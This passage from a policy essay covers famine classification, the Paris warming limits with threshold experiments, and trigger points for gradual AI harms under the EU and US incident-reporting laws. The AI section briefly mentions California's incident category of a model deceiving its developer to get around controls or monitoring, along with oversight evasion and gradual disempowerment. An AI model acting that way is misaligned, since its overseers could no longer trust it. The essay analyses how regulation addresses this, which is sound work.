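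The same problem arose in two more districts of North Darfur. IPC's *Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities* (2026) reports that surveys in December 2025 found acute malnutrition in 52.9 percent of young children in Um Baru and 34 percent in Kernoi. The report was an alert, which the IPC uses to draw attention to new evidence and not to classify an area. The aid group Action contre la Faim nevertheless counted the two districts among Sudan's territories "in active famine". Its staff may well have been right about the situation there, but passing the malnutrition threshold meets only one of the three conditions for a famine classification.

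By May 2026, no part of Sudan was classified in famine, although 14 areas were at risk and about 135,000 people were in Catastrophe. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) attributes the improvement in El Fasher and Kadugli largely to people leaving for places where they could get somewhat more food. An area can therefore leave Phase 5 because its starving residents have left, and someone who looks only at the map could wrongly conclude that conditions there have recovered.

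The situation has since worsened again. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that in October surveyors found acute malnutrition in 38 percent of children in one South Darfur camp and 30.8 percent in another. The committee said it still lacked enough survey data for a full analysis.

### Gaza: disputes over the numbers

The committee has reviewed Gaza repeatedly since the war there began in October 2023. In March 2024 it projected famine in the north within weeks. In June, after more food had arrived, it found that the available evidence did not show famine. A warning that leads people to send food will often look like a false alarm afterwards, and it is hard to know what would have happened without it.

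That December, FEWS NET projected famine in northern Gaza, then withdrew its report after the US ambassador to Israel publicly attacked it. The Associated Press reported that American officials had asked for the retraction. The ambassador said the report overestimated how many people remained in the area, and his objection had some basis because estimates varied widely. But the United States was both the network's main funder and Israel's closest ally, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the withdrawal was a technical correction or a response to political pressure.

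In August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) found famine, with reasonable evidence, in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar or worse, but recommended leaving that governorate unclassified because it had too little evidence about the people there.

Israel's foreign ministry said there was no famine and that the finding rested on "Hamas lies", according to L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025). Critics also accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 percent. Alex de Waal, director of the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC this was false. Surveyors had followed standard practice by measuring children's arms when full data were unavailable, and the 15 percent threshold applies to that measure. De Waal added that Israel would not allow the surveys that could have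 produced better data.

The formula made part of the dispute easier to check, though it did not settle it. Anyone can look up which threshold belongs to which measurement, whereas nobody could check a claim that hunger was "catastrophic". The formula also gave the parties a reason to fight over access to evidence, because an army that wants to avoid a famine finding can keep surveyors out, often by the same means it uses to block food.

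More food reached Gaza after a ceasefire in October 2025, and in December the UN (2025) reported that no part of the territory was in famine. According to the Food Security Portal, all of Gaza is now in Phase 3, with 1.4 million people facing high levels of food insecurity through December 2026.

### Waiting for the top phase

A famine finding attracts far more attention than a report that an area has moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4. This gives aid groups a reason to use the word "famine" early, as Action contre la Faim did, and may lead donors to wait until they hear it.

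Yet most people in danger live outside famine areas. In September 2025, Sudan had about 375,000 people in Phase 5 and 6.3 million in Phase 4. In a hypothetical famine area of 100,000 people, a rate of 2.5 deaths per 10,000 a day would mean 25 deaths a day. In a Phase 4 region of 2 million, a rate of 1 per 10,000 would mean 200. Both counts include people who would have died anyway. People in the famine area face a greater risk, but a donor who helps only them would not reach most of the people who die.

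The label also depends on how concentrated the hunger is. In 2017, the committee found famine in part of South Sudan when 80,000 people were in Phase 5. In 2022, Somalia had 214,000 people in Phase 5, but the committee found only a risk of famine.

The IPC's manual calls for urgent action in Phases 3 and 4, without waiting for a famine classification. A graphic from the WFP, the UN's food agency, describes Phase 4 as "the final warning for action". The IPC also issues risk-of-famine statements based on a plausible worst case. It issued one for displaced people around the Somali town of Baidoa, then lifted it in November 2026 because the severe floods it had considered did not come, according to IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026). Aid sent in response would still have been needed, because the people there remained in Phase 4.

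This is a good answer to the charge that using the scale means waiting for mass death, but it is less help to a donor who has to choose between emergencies. In May 2026, 19.5 million Sudanese, 41 percent of the population, were in Phase 3 or worse. If all of them need urgent help and there is not enough money, donors still have to set priorities, and the top phase is an easy criterion to use.

Aid to the five countries with the gravest hunger fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025, according to a UN official quoted in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026). The official warned that the cuts were also reducing data collection. The cuts can therefore make a famine more likely and also harder to confirm.

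A famine classification does not oblige anyone to pay, and it adds no other legal duty for donors or governments. International law forbids starving civilians as a method of war, but that ban applies in every IPC phase. Unlike the limits on Danish pig farms, the famine threshold is not a trigger point, because crossing it does not require any action. The 2025 humanitarian plan for Sudan received 38.7 percent of the money it needed, although the IPC had announced famine there in December 2024 and did so again in November 2025.

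## The 1.5 and 2 °C limits on global warming

Governments tried to set a limit on global warming that would come before most of the harm, whereas a famine classification comes after people have started to die in large numbers. The world's average temperature rises by a few hundredths of a degree a year. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep it "well below" 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit the rise to 1.5 °C.

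### Where the numbers came from

The UN climate convention of 1992 committed governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't specify how much warming would be dangerous. According to National Geographic, several international scientific panels suggested a limit of 2 °C in the early 1990s, partly to preserve the fairly stable conditions of the previous 12,000 years. The European Union adopted the figure in 1996. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 made it a global goal and attributed it to "the scientific view", and formal UN decisions followed.

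Many countries, including low-lying island states, thought a 2 °C limit was too high. By 2015 more than 100 of them supported a limit of 1.5 °C, and a UN expert review had rejected the idea that warming of up to 2 °C was safe. The Paris Agreement included both limits.

### No cliff at either number

Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had ever defended 2 °C as a safe level of warming. They describe the target as a political compromise between what seemed achievable and what seemed tolerable. A history of the target quoted in NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* concludes that it "emerged nearly by chance", and that policymakers took it for a scientific result while scientists considered it political.

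Most large-scale changes in the physical climate grow smoothly with temperature, though the damage can grow faster. Very hot days become about six times as common with 1 °C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2 °C, a steep but continuous increase. Some parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, may have their own thresholds. Knutti and colleagues found little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet, and if there is one, nobody knows where it is. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) warns that talk of tipping points encourages people to mistake policy benchmarks for properties of the climate.

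Knutti and colleagues still see a use for the number, which they compare to a speed limit. Nothing special happens to a car at 51 kilometres an hour, but drivers need to know the rule, and a round number is easy to remember. Temperature is also a good indicator, because scientists have measured it for more than a century and know what drives it. And since warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, a temperature limit implies a fixed budget of emissions, which a promise to avoid "danger" does not. Net emissions must therefore eventually fall to about zero to stay within any such limit.

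No government controls the world's temperature. *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), a reply to defenders of the limit, argues for indicators based on what firms and governments can deliver. Denmark's limits on pig antibiotics used such an indicator.

### Why one hot year is not a breach

The Paris limits apply to long-term averages because natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can push a single year well above the trend. Scientists usually average temperatures over about 20 years and compare the result with 1850–1900, because reliable global measurements don't go back much further.

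The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, put 2023 at 1.46 °C above that baseline, 2024 at 1.55 °C and 2025 at 1.43 °C, each give or take 0.13 °C. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47 °C for January to September 2026. The EU's Copernicus service considers it virtually certain that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5 °C, and expects the average for 2023–2026 to exceed it too, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). The four-year average is close enough to 1.5 °C that the choice of dataset can affect whether it is above or below. On the WMO's central estimates, 2026 would have to reach 1.56 °C for the average to reach 1.5 °C.

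Averaging also delays the finding that warming has passed a limit. If the underlying trend rises by 0.025 °C a year, the average of the latest 20 years will be about 0.24 °C below the trend's current value and will reach 1.5 °C nine and a half years after the trend does. Scientists can shorten the delay by adding forecasts to the measurements, but the finding then depends partly on a model.

In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that a breach of 1.5 °C, measured over several decades, was "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

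### An experiment with a real cliff

Would governments have done better if there had been a cliff? Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played for money in groups of ten. The rules were as follows:

- Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each.
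- Every chip in the pool, whoever bought it, paid each of the ten players €0.05.
- If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. A separate €20 that they could not spend ensured that nobody ended up out of pocket.
- Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution. Neither was binding. They then chose how much to give.

In some games, players knew the threshold was 150 chips, and 8 of 10 groups reached it. In others, a spinning wheel picked the threshold after everyone had contributed, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. None of those 10 groups avoided the loss. They contributed 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when the threshold was known. But when players knew the threshold and were uncertain only about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided the loss.

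The difference arises because withholding one chip can cost a player far more than it saves. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips. A player who gives 14 saves €1, but the group falls one chip short and the player loses €15.05, including the €0.05 that the chip would have paid. Contributing is therefore in each player's interest as long as the others contribute. Economists call this a coordination game, because the players want the same outcome and only need to trust one another to aim for it. The chance to make pledges matters because everyone giving nothing is also stable, since one person can't reach 150 alone.

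If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, and everyone gives 20 chips to be safe, a player who withholds one chip still saves €1 but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the lost €0.05. The player comes out ahead, although withholding the chip costs the group €2. Every player has the same incentive, so the pool shrinks. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by contributing less, whatever the others do, and all end up worse off.

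By the same arithmetic, contributing becomes worthwhile once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips (€15 divided by the €0.95 that withholding an expensive chip saves). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by narrowing the range. The table's second column gives the average cost to a player of withholding one chip when the group would otherwise be safe. Withholding the chip always saves €1.

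| Possible thresholds | Cost of withholding a chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 games, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range only ten chips wider, every group suffered it. Better science might therefore not improve cooperation until it is very precise, and then improve it a great deal. The top and bottom rows are probably the same games as in the 2012 results, because they match so closely. The later paper therefore extends the first experiment but doesn't independently confirm it.

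### A certain number without a certain penalty

Negotiators can write a precise temperature limit into a treaty, but they can't make crossing it cause sudden damage. The 2 °C limit is as precise as the 150-chip threshold, but crossing it brings no equivalent of the €15 loss, since a world at 2.01 °C will be only slightly worse than one at 1.99 °C. Any temperatures at which damage would rise abruptly are unknown, so governments are in the position of the players who faced the spinning wheel. Those players proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged 158 between them and gave 77. Barrett and Dannenberg saw a similar pattern in the Copenhagen Accord, where countries agreed on 2 °C and then made pledges that would almost certainly miss it.

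An arbitrary number can still work if someone attaches a penalty to it, as Denmark did for its pig farms. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, so joining is in a country's interest. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own pledge and sets no penalty for missing it.

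The experiments can't show how governments behave. The players were students with equal wealth who made one decision about a few euros, whereas countries differ widely and negotiate every year. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that players contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when the harm was purely gradual, though still not enough. Talk of dangerous warming may have had a similar effect.

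### Laws changed more than emissions

The limits gave legislators and judges something to measure policies against. In 2019, after UN scientists had compared the effects of 1.5 and 2 °C, Britain replaced its goal of cutting emissions by 80 percent with net zero by 2050. That December, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. That was the low end of the range that UN scientists had given for rich countries under a 2 °C goal. The Netherlands narrowly complied, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court found that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, and legislators moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

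Judges have found it harder to decide what a global limit requires of a single company. In 2024, a Dutch appeal court overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent because the court could not derive a specific percentage for one company from the global goal.

Expected warming has also fallen. In 2015, Knutti and colleagues thought the world was heading for 3 to 5 °C by 2100. UNEP now expects 2.8 °C under current policies, or 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their national plans, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

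Yet emissions haven't fallen. They were the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 8 percent higher. Part of that difference came from solar and wind power spreading faster than the most optimistic forecasts, rather than from the limits. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without the limits. The limits probably led governments to pass climate laws sooner, but those laws were far too weak to keep warming below 1.5 or 2 °C.

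### After the line

Knutti and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had settled whether a temperature limit was one the world must never exceed or a long-term goal that it could overshoot for a while. Now that warming can no longer be kept below 1.5 °C, UNEP treats the limit as a long-term goal. In its new "lowest possible" scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, partly through the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Rogelj (2026), a co-author of the 2015 critique, writes that the question is now how far temperatures will rise beyond 1.5 °C, for how long, and how to bring them back down.

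UN bodies disagreed about what this meant for the target. UNEP said governments could still keep the Paris goals within reach. UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), published the same day by a UN information office, called the 1.5 °C goal "no longer viable" in its headline. A month later, a draft decision for the annual climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), expressed "deep concern" that warming would pass 1.5 °C and promised to limit the size and length of the overshoot. Countries never adopted the conference's main pact, which the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes that the pact lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

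The limit was weak because it does not mark a cliff, but that is also a good reason not to give up after crossing it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, once a group could no longer reach the threshold, buying another expensive chip would have been a waste, because it cost €1 and returned only €0.50 to the whole group. With warming, stopping at 1.6 °C is still better than stopping at 1.7 °C. Campaigners who present 1.5 °C as a cliff make a slow trend look like a sudden shift, as the graph of the frozen lake did. This may win attention before the limit is crossed, but it also gives people a reason to despair afterwards. Overshooting does cause lasting harm, since a return to 1.5 °C would not bring back extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet.

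Changing the benchmark scenario can also make failure look smaller. Countries' pledges for 2035 would leave a gap of 25 billion tonnes under the old 1.5 °C scenario and 16 billion under the new one, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The 9-billion-tonne difference comes from the change of scenario, not from any cut in emissions. UNEP had a good reason for the change, because the old scenario assumed that reductions had begun in 2020, and it published both figures. But someone who saw only the latest gap each year could think that countries were catching up.

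A goal for 2100 is also hard to enforce, because no politician now in office will have to answer for missing it. The new scenario has earlier checkpoints: emissions should be 18 percent below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45 percent below it by 2035. If countries keep their current pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035.

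## Setting trigger points for gradual AI harm

The Paris Agreement has numerical limits but no penalty for crossing them. AI laws have almost the opposite weakness. They give companies duties and deadlines, some as short as 24 hours, but the reporting deadlines start only when an incident occurs.

### What the law counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, describes a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

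- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the developer of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The developer has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

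This duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody yet. In July, the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their developers substantially modify them.

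The delay does not affect the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind popular chatbots, according to the National Law Review. The EU AI Act already requires their developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

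- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

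A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

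New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but allows only 72 hours for an ordinary report (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk). Illinois has also enacted incident-reporting rules for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The OECD uses broader definitions. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm, including harm to communities. It calls events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm AI hazards. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) said that incident monitoring under the AI Act should match the OECD's framework wherever possible. But the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only outcomes that have already occurred, and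 the OECD's definitions create no duty to report. The Act has a separate duty that comes closer to covering hazards. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that develops or uses a high-risk system must inform the authorities if it finds that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Three gradual harms under these rules

| Gradual harm | EU serious-incident rules | California and New York | OECD definitions |
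|---|---|---|---|
| A review team slowly stops catching errors | No report until an error leads to a listed outcome | No report | Arguably a hazard |
| More and more users rely heavily on a chatbot | No report unless someone dies or suffers another listed outcome | No report | A hazard, or an incident if it damages health |
| The share of human-written sources falls | No report | No report | An incident only if it harms communities |

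The incident rules would at most require a company to report a particular case that one of these trends helped cause, not the trend itself.

Suppose a company's reviewers check an AI system's hiring recommendations and begin to overlook unlawful discrimination. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the system's developer might have to report a case of discrimination as a breach of fundamental rights. A fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch would not itself be a serious incident. The developer or its customer would have to warn the authorities if it found that the system put people's rights at risk, but the Act doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers would have to miss for that to be the case. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the discrimination, so a team that gets worse at noticing errors could produce fewer reports, and a regulator who counted reports might think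 that oversight had improved.

SB 53 comes closer to covering a gradual decline in review inside AI companies. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could include its reviewers' error rate in these summaries, but doesn't have to.

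In the EU, reliance on a chatbot could lead to a report if a user died and the developer thought a link to the chatbot was reasonably likely, but a rise in average loneliness would not lead to one. In California, even 60 deaths after 60 separate conversations would probably not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, because they would not arise from a single incident. SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, will at least produce an annual count of referrals to crisis services.

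The share of human-written sources can fall without any malfunction, since an AI system that fills a website with text may be doing exactly what its user asked. Another part of the AI Act could make this harm easier to measure. Developers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the marks survive copying and editing, researchers could count them instead of relying on error-prone detectors, but nobody would be required to act, however large the share of marked pages became.

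The part of the AI Act best suited to addressing gradual harms is probably its requirement for post-market monitoring. Developers of high-risk systems must keep collecting and reviewing experience from the systems' use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. It could use the template to ask for results that reveal a trend, such as how many errors human reviewers miss each quarter.

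### Why compute and capability limits measure something else

The 10^26 line is based on the computing power used to train a model. That number may not change even if people consult the model twice a week when it is released and twenty times a day three years later. Companies also set thresholds for capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Tests for these capabilities measure what a model can do, so they don't detect reviewers' loss of skill, which a more accurate model can make worse. Models far below the 10^26 line can also fill the web with text.

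A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which companies have duties. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training begins, and a regulator can apply the same number to everyone. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. A regulator could use computing power to decide which companies have to measure a gradual harm, and a separate indicator to decide when those companies have to act.

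### Six decisions

Designing a trigger point for a gradual harm involves six decisions, which are easiest to make in this order:

1. Choose an indicator. For a review team, it could be the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers miss each month.
2. Fix a baseline, ideally from before people began to rely on the AI. A baseline that moved with recent results would hide a steady decline.
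3. Set a threshold, such as a miss rate of 20 percent.
4. Name an owner, a person or body with the authority to act and no bonus that depends on ignoring the result.
5. Specify the required action and a deadline. The first step should be cheap, with stricter ones if it fails, as in Denmark's yellow card scheme.
6. Write a rule for revision that states who may change the threshold, when, and what reasons they must publish.

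In a footnote, Kasirzadeh lists four things to consider when setting critical thresholds for AI's social risks: the likelihood and impact of the harm, how risks reached critical points in the past, the views of a diverse range of experts, and regular monitoring to keep the threshold up to date. She leaves evaluating such thresholds to other work.

Kasirzadeh's last point, that thresholds should reflect "societal shifts", conflicts somewhat with a fixed baseline. A society's growing tolerance of unchecked AI would be one such shift, and a threshold that adjusted to it would never be crossed. The owner can avoid this by keeping the original baseline and publishing every result against it, even after changing the threshold. Readers could then see both that the miss rate had doubled and that someone had decided to accept this.

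SB 53 has a partial revision rule. Large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but if they make a material change to their safety framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is stricter than the rules for opioid distributors, who could raise their own limits without explanation, but it does not stop a company from relaxing a threshold it is about to reach.

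### A review team that gets slightly worse each month

Suppose a company plants errors in an AI system's output every month and counts how many its reviewers miss. The miss rate is 10 percent in the first month and rises by one percentage point a month. The company could use any of three rules to set a trigger point.

The simplest trigger is to act if the miss rate jumps by 3 points in a month. This rule never fires, because the rate never rises by more than one point in a month. Another is to act when the rate reaches 20 percent, which happens in month 11.

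The third rule uses a cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running total, *S*, of how far the results have exceeded the baseline:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + miss rate − 10 − 1)

The 10 is the baseline miss rate. The 1 is an allowance, so a result one point above the baseline adds nothing to *S*. The "max" stops *S* from falling below zero, since otherwise a run of good months could hide a later decline. The company acts when *S* exceeds 8.

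| Month | Miss rate | Change in a month | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | 0 |
| 2 | 11% | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | +1 | 3 |
| 5 | 14% | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 15% | +1 | 10 |

In month 5, for example, *S* is 3 + 14 − 10 − 1 = 6. The alarm goes off in month 6, five months before the miss rate reaches 20 percent. If 100 real errors pass through the team each month and the company can immediately restore the original miss rate, acting in month 6 would prevent 40 missed errors in months 7 to 11.

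The cumulative sum works because it adds up small excesses that would each look harmless alone. It needs a fixed baseline and a record of past results, which a manager who only compares this month with last month does not have.

### The cost of false alarms

Test results vary by chance. If the company plants 100 errors a month and reviewers miss 10 percent of them in the long run, a typical month's result will differ from 10 percent by about 3 points. Any rule will therefore sometimes fire when the long-run miss rate hasn't changed.

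The middle column below assumes the steady decline in the example, without random variation. The last column assumes that the true miss rate stays at 10 percent and the company plants 100 errors a month.

| Rule | When it detects the decline | How often it fires by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 3 points in a month | Never | More than one month in four |
| Miss rate of 20% | Month 11 | About once in 40 years |
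| Cumulative sum above 8 | Month 6 | About once in four years |
| Cumulative sum above 12 | Month 7 | About once in ten years |

The jump rule is the worst of the four, because it misses a steady decline and constantly reacts to noise. Choosing among the other three involves a trade-off. Raising the cumulative sum's alarm level from 8 to 12 would delay detection by a month but more than halve false alarms. Planting more errors would reduce the noise but take more of the reviewers' time.

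The right balance depends on what people do after an alarm. If the first step is to repeat the test with 400 planted errors, a false alarm every four years does little harm. If the first step is to switch off an AI system that helps radiologists find cancer, a false alarm could harm patients, so that step should require much stronger evidence. The balance also depends on the number of teams, because a regulator who applied the more sensitive rule to 1,000 teams would receive about 23 false alarms a month even if no team was getting worse.

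### Arbitrary lines and gamed measures

The choice of 8 as the alarm level is somewhat arbitrary, since 7 or 9 would work almost as well. The company can publish how quickly each level would detect a decline and how often it would go off by chance, so that people can debate which tradeoff to accept. The exact number matters less if the response is gradual. If crossing a single threshold brought one drastic penalty, teams just above and just below it would be treated very differently for nearly identical results, as districts are near the famine threshold.

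Gaming is a more serious problem. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, or a manager may plant easy ones to get a good score. The company can reduce this risk by having an outsider choose the errors, basing them on real mistakes, and not announcing which outputs contain them. It can also audit a sample of real approved work. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors while the audit keeps finding more real errors they missed, the test no longer measures how well they catch real errors.

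A chatbot company could narrow its detector's definition of emotional reliance and report a lower rate without having helped any users. Banning changes to the detector would be a mistake, because there may be good reasons for them. The company could instead run the old and new versions on the same sample for a year and publish both results.

### Late alarms and moving thresholds

An indicator can also change too late to be useful. By the time a hospital sees more deaths from missed cancers, its doctors may have been losing skill for years. The hospital could track an earlier sign, such as how long doctors spend reviewing each case. But early indicators are less reliable, because a doctor may be faster through experience rather than carelessness. A sensible rule would be to test doctors with planted errors when reviewing time falls, and to impose restrictions if they do poorly.

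People who have to act when a threshold is reached have a reason to raise it. To limit this, the rule for revising thresholds can allow changes only on fixed dates, give the decision to an outside body, and forbid loosening while an alarm is active. But a badly chosen threshold would then continue to do harm until the next review date. An emergency exception could address this if the threshold's owner had to publish the reasons and the exception expired automatically after, say, three months.

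### When nobody has the power to act

A threshold has little effect if nobody has to act when it is crossed. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most international institutions cannot enforce rules on AI. They recommend that governments give themselves crisis powers in advance, with "pre-defined trigger conditions" and democratic accountability. They have sudden crises in mind, but a legislature could write an indicator of gradual harm into the same kind of law. For example, the law could require a health minister to order an inquiry if reviewers' miss rates at hospitals rose over two years.

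The penalty must also be large enough to matter. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced the unit in November 2026. The maximum fine under the Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large frontier developers, as the Act defines them, have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would cost any of them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Office can be tougher on companies it supervises directly. It can charge them up to 5 percent of their average daily income or turnover for each day they delay complying with certain orders.

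These answers work less well for shared knowledge, because no company or government controls the whole web. Individual organizations could still take responsibility for the parts they control. A search company could commit to reviewing its ranking rules if AI text passed a certain share of its top results, much as Deezer acted after AI tracks passed half of its uploads. Such a trigger would not protect the web as a whole, and the company could abandon it at any time.

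### Measuring human influence

Some of the most serious harms may be the hardest to measure. If people gradually lose influence over society, no test with planted errors will show it. Kulveit and colleagues suggested several indicators in their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment:

- In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.
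- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content AI produces, and how common close relationships between people and AI are.
- In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts and policymaking.

These indicators mostly measure how much AI does, not how little influence people have. AI's share of GDP could rise while voters kept full control of how to tax and spend the proceeds. Laws were also becoming more complex long before AI could write them. A better measure would show whether institutions still respond when people want something different. For instance, a ministry could switch off its AI systems for a day each year and count how many decisions its staff could still make and justify. This would resemble the stress tests Vredenburgh wants for social systems, but it would measure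 only the ability to take back control, which a ministry might keep but never use.

Two proposals from 2026 concern individual users. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of disempowerment potential in Claude conversations could become a regular indicator, although they rated each conversation separately. Li and colleagues call for assessments that follow the same people over repeated use and record changes in their beliefs, behaviour and choices. Such studies could detect slow changes that are not visible in any single conversation, but they would be slower and more expensive, and researchers would still need a comparison group to separate the effect of AI from other influences.

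None of these proposals yet has a threshold that researchers could defend with evidence. Setting one too early could do harm, because an organisation may focus on the number and neglect whatever it leaves out. Li and colleagues warn of a blind spot when organisations treat what is easy to count as a complete account of safety. They argue that uncertainty about a harm is a reason to design a suitable study and should not automatically lower its priority. For human influence, the most defensible trigger for now may be one that requires further investigation. For example, if the proportion of corporate decisions made by AI doubled in two years, the trigger could require a government to commission a study of who can still overrule those decisions.

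### Data that only developers hold

Outsiders can measure some gradual harms without help from AI companies. Anyone can run an AI-text detector on Common Crawl's archive of web pages, and a hospital can test its own radiologists. But developers hold the most important records of chatbot reliance. Only they can see, across all their users, how often people return, what they ask for, how they respond to advice, and whether their use changed after a model update. Only developers know how often users of their coding agents approve actions, and how carefully their staff check the AI systems they use internally. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, and they recommend more ways of sharing it with governments.

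The American laws will make little of this public. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from its public records law, and from January 2027 it will publish only annual, anonymised totals of critical safety incidents. New York will begin similar reports in 2028. Some secrecy is justified because the records may contain trade secrets or help attackers, and chatbot conversations can be extremely private. But a company could publish a monthly rate of heavy reliance without releasing any conversations, and let an independent auditor check the calculation.

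Measuring the baseline is the most urgent part, because companies may delete the records needed to calculate it later. Sharma and colleagues already faced this problem when they looked for a trend in Claude conversations. If developers do not measure reliance in 2026, a regulator in 2030 may be unable to tell how much it has risen.
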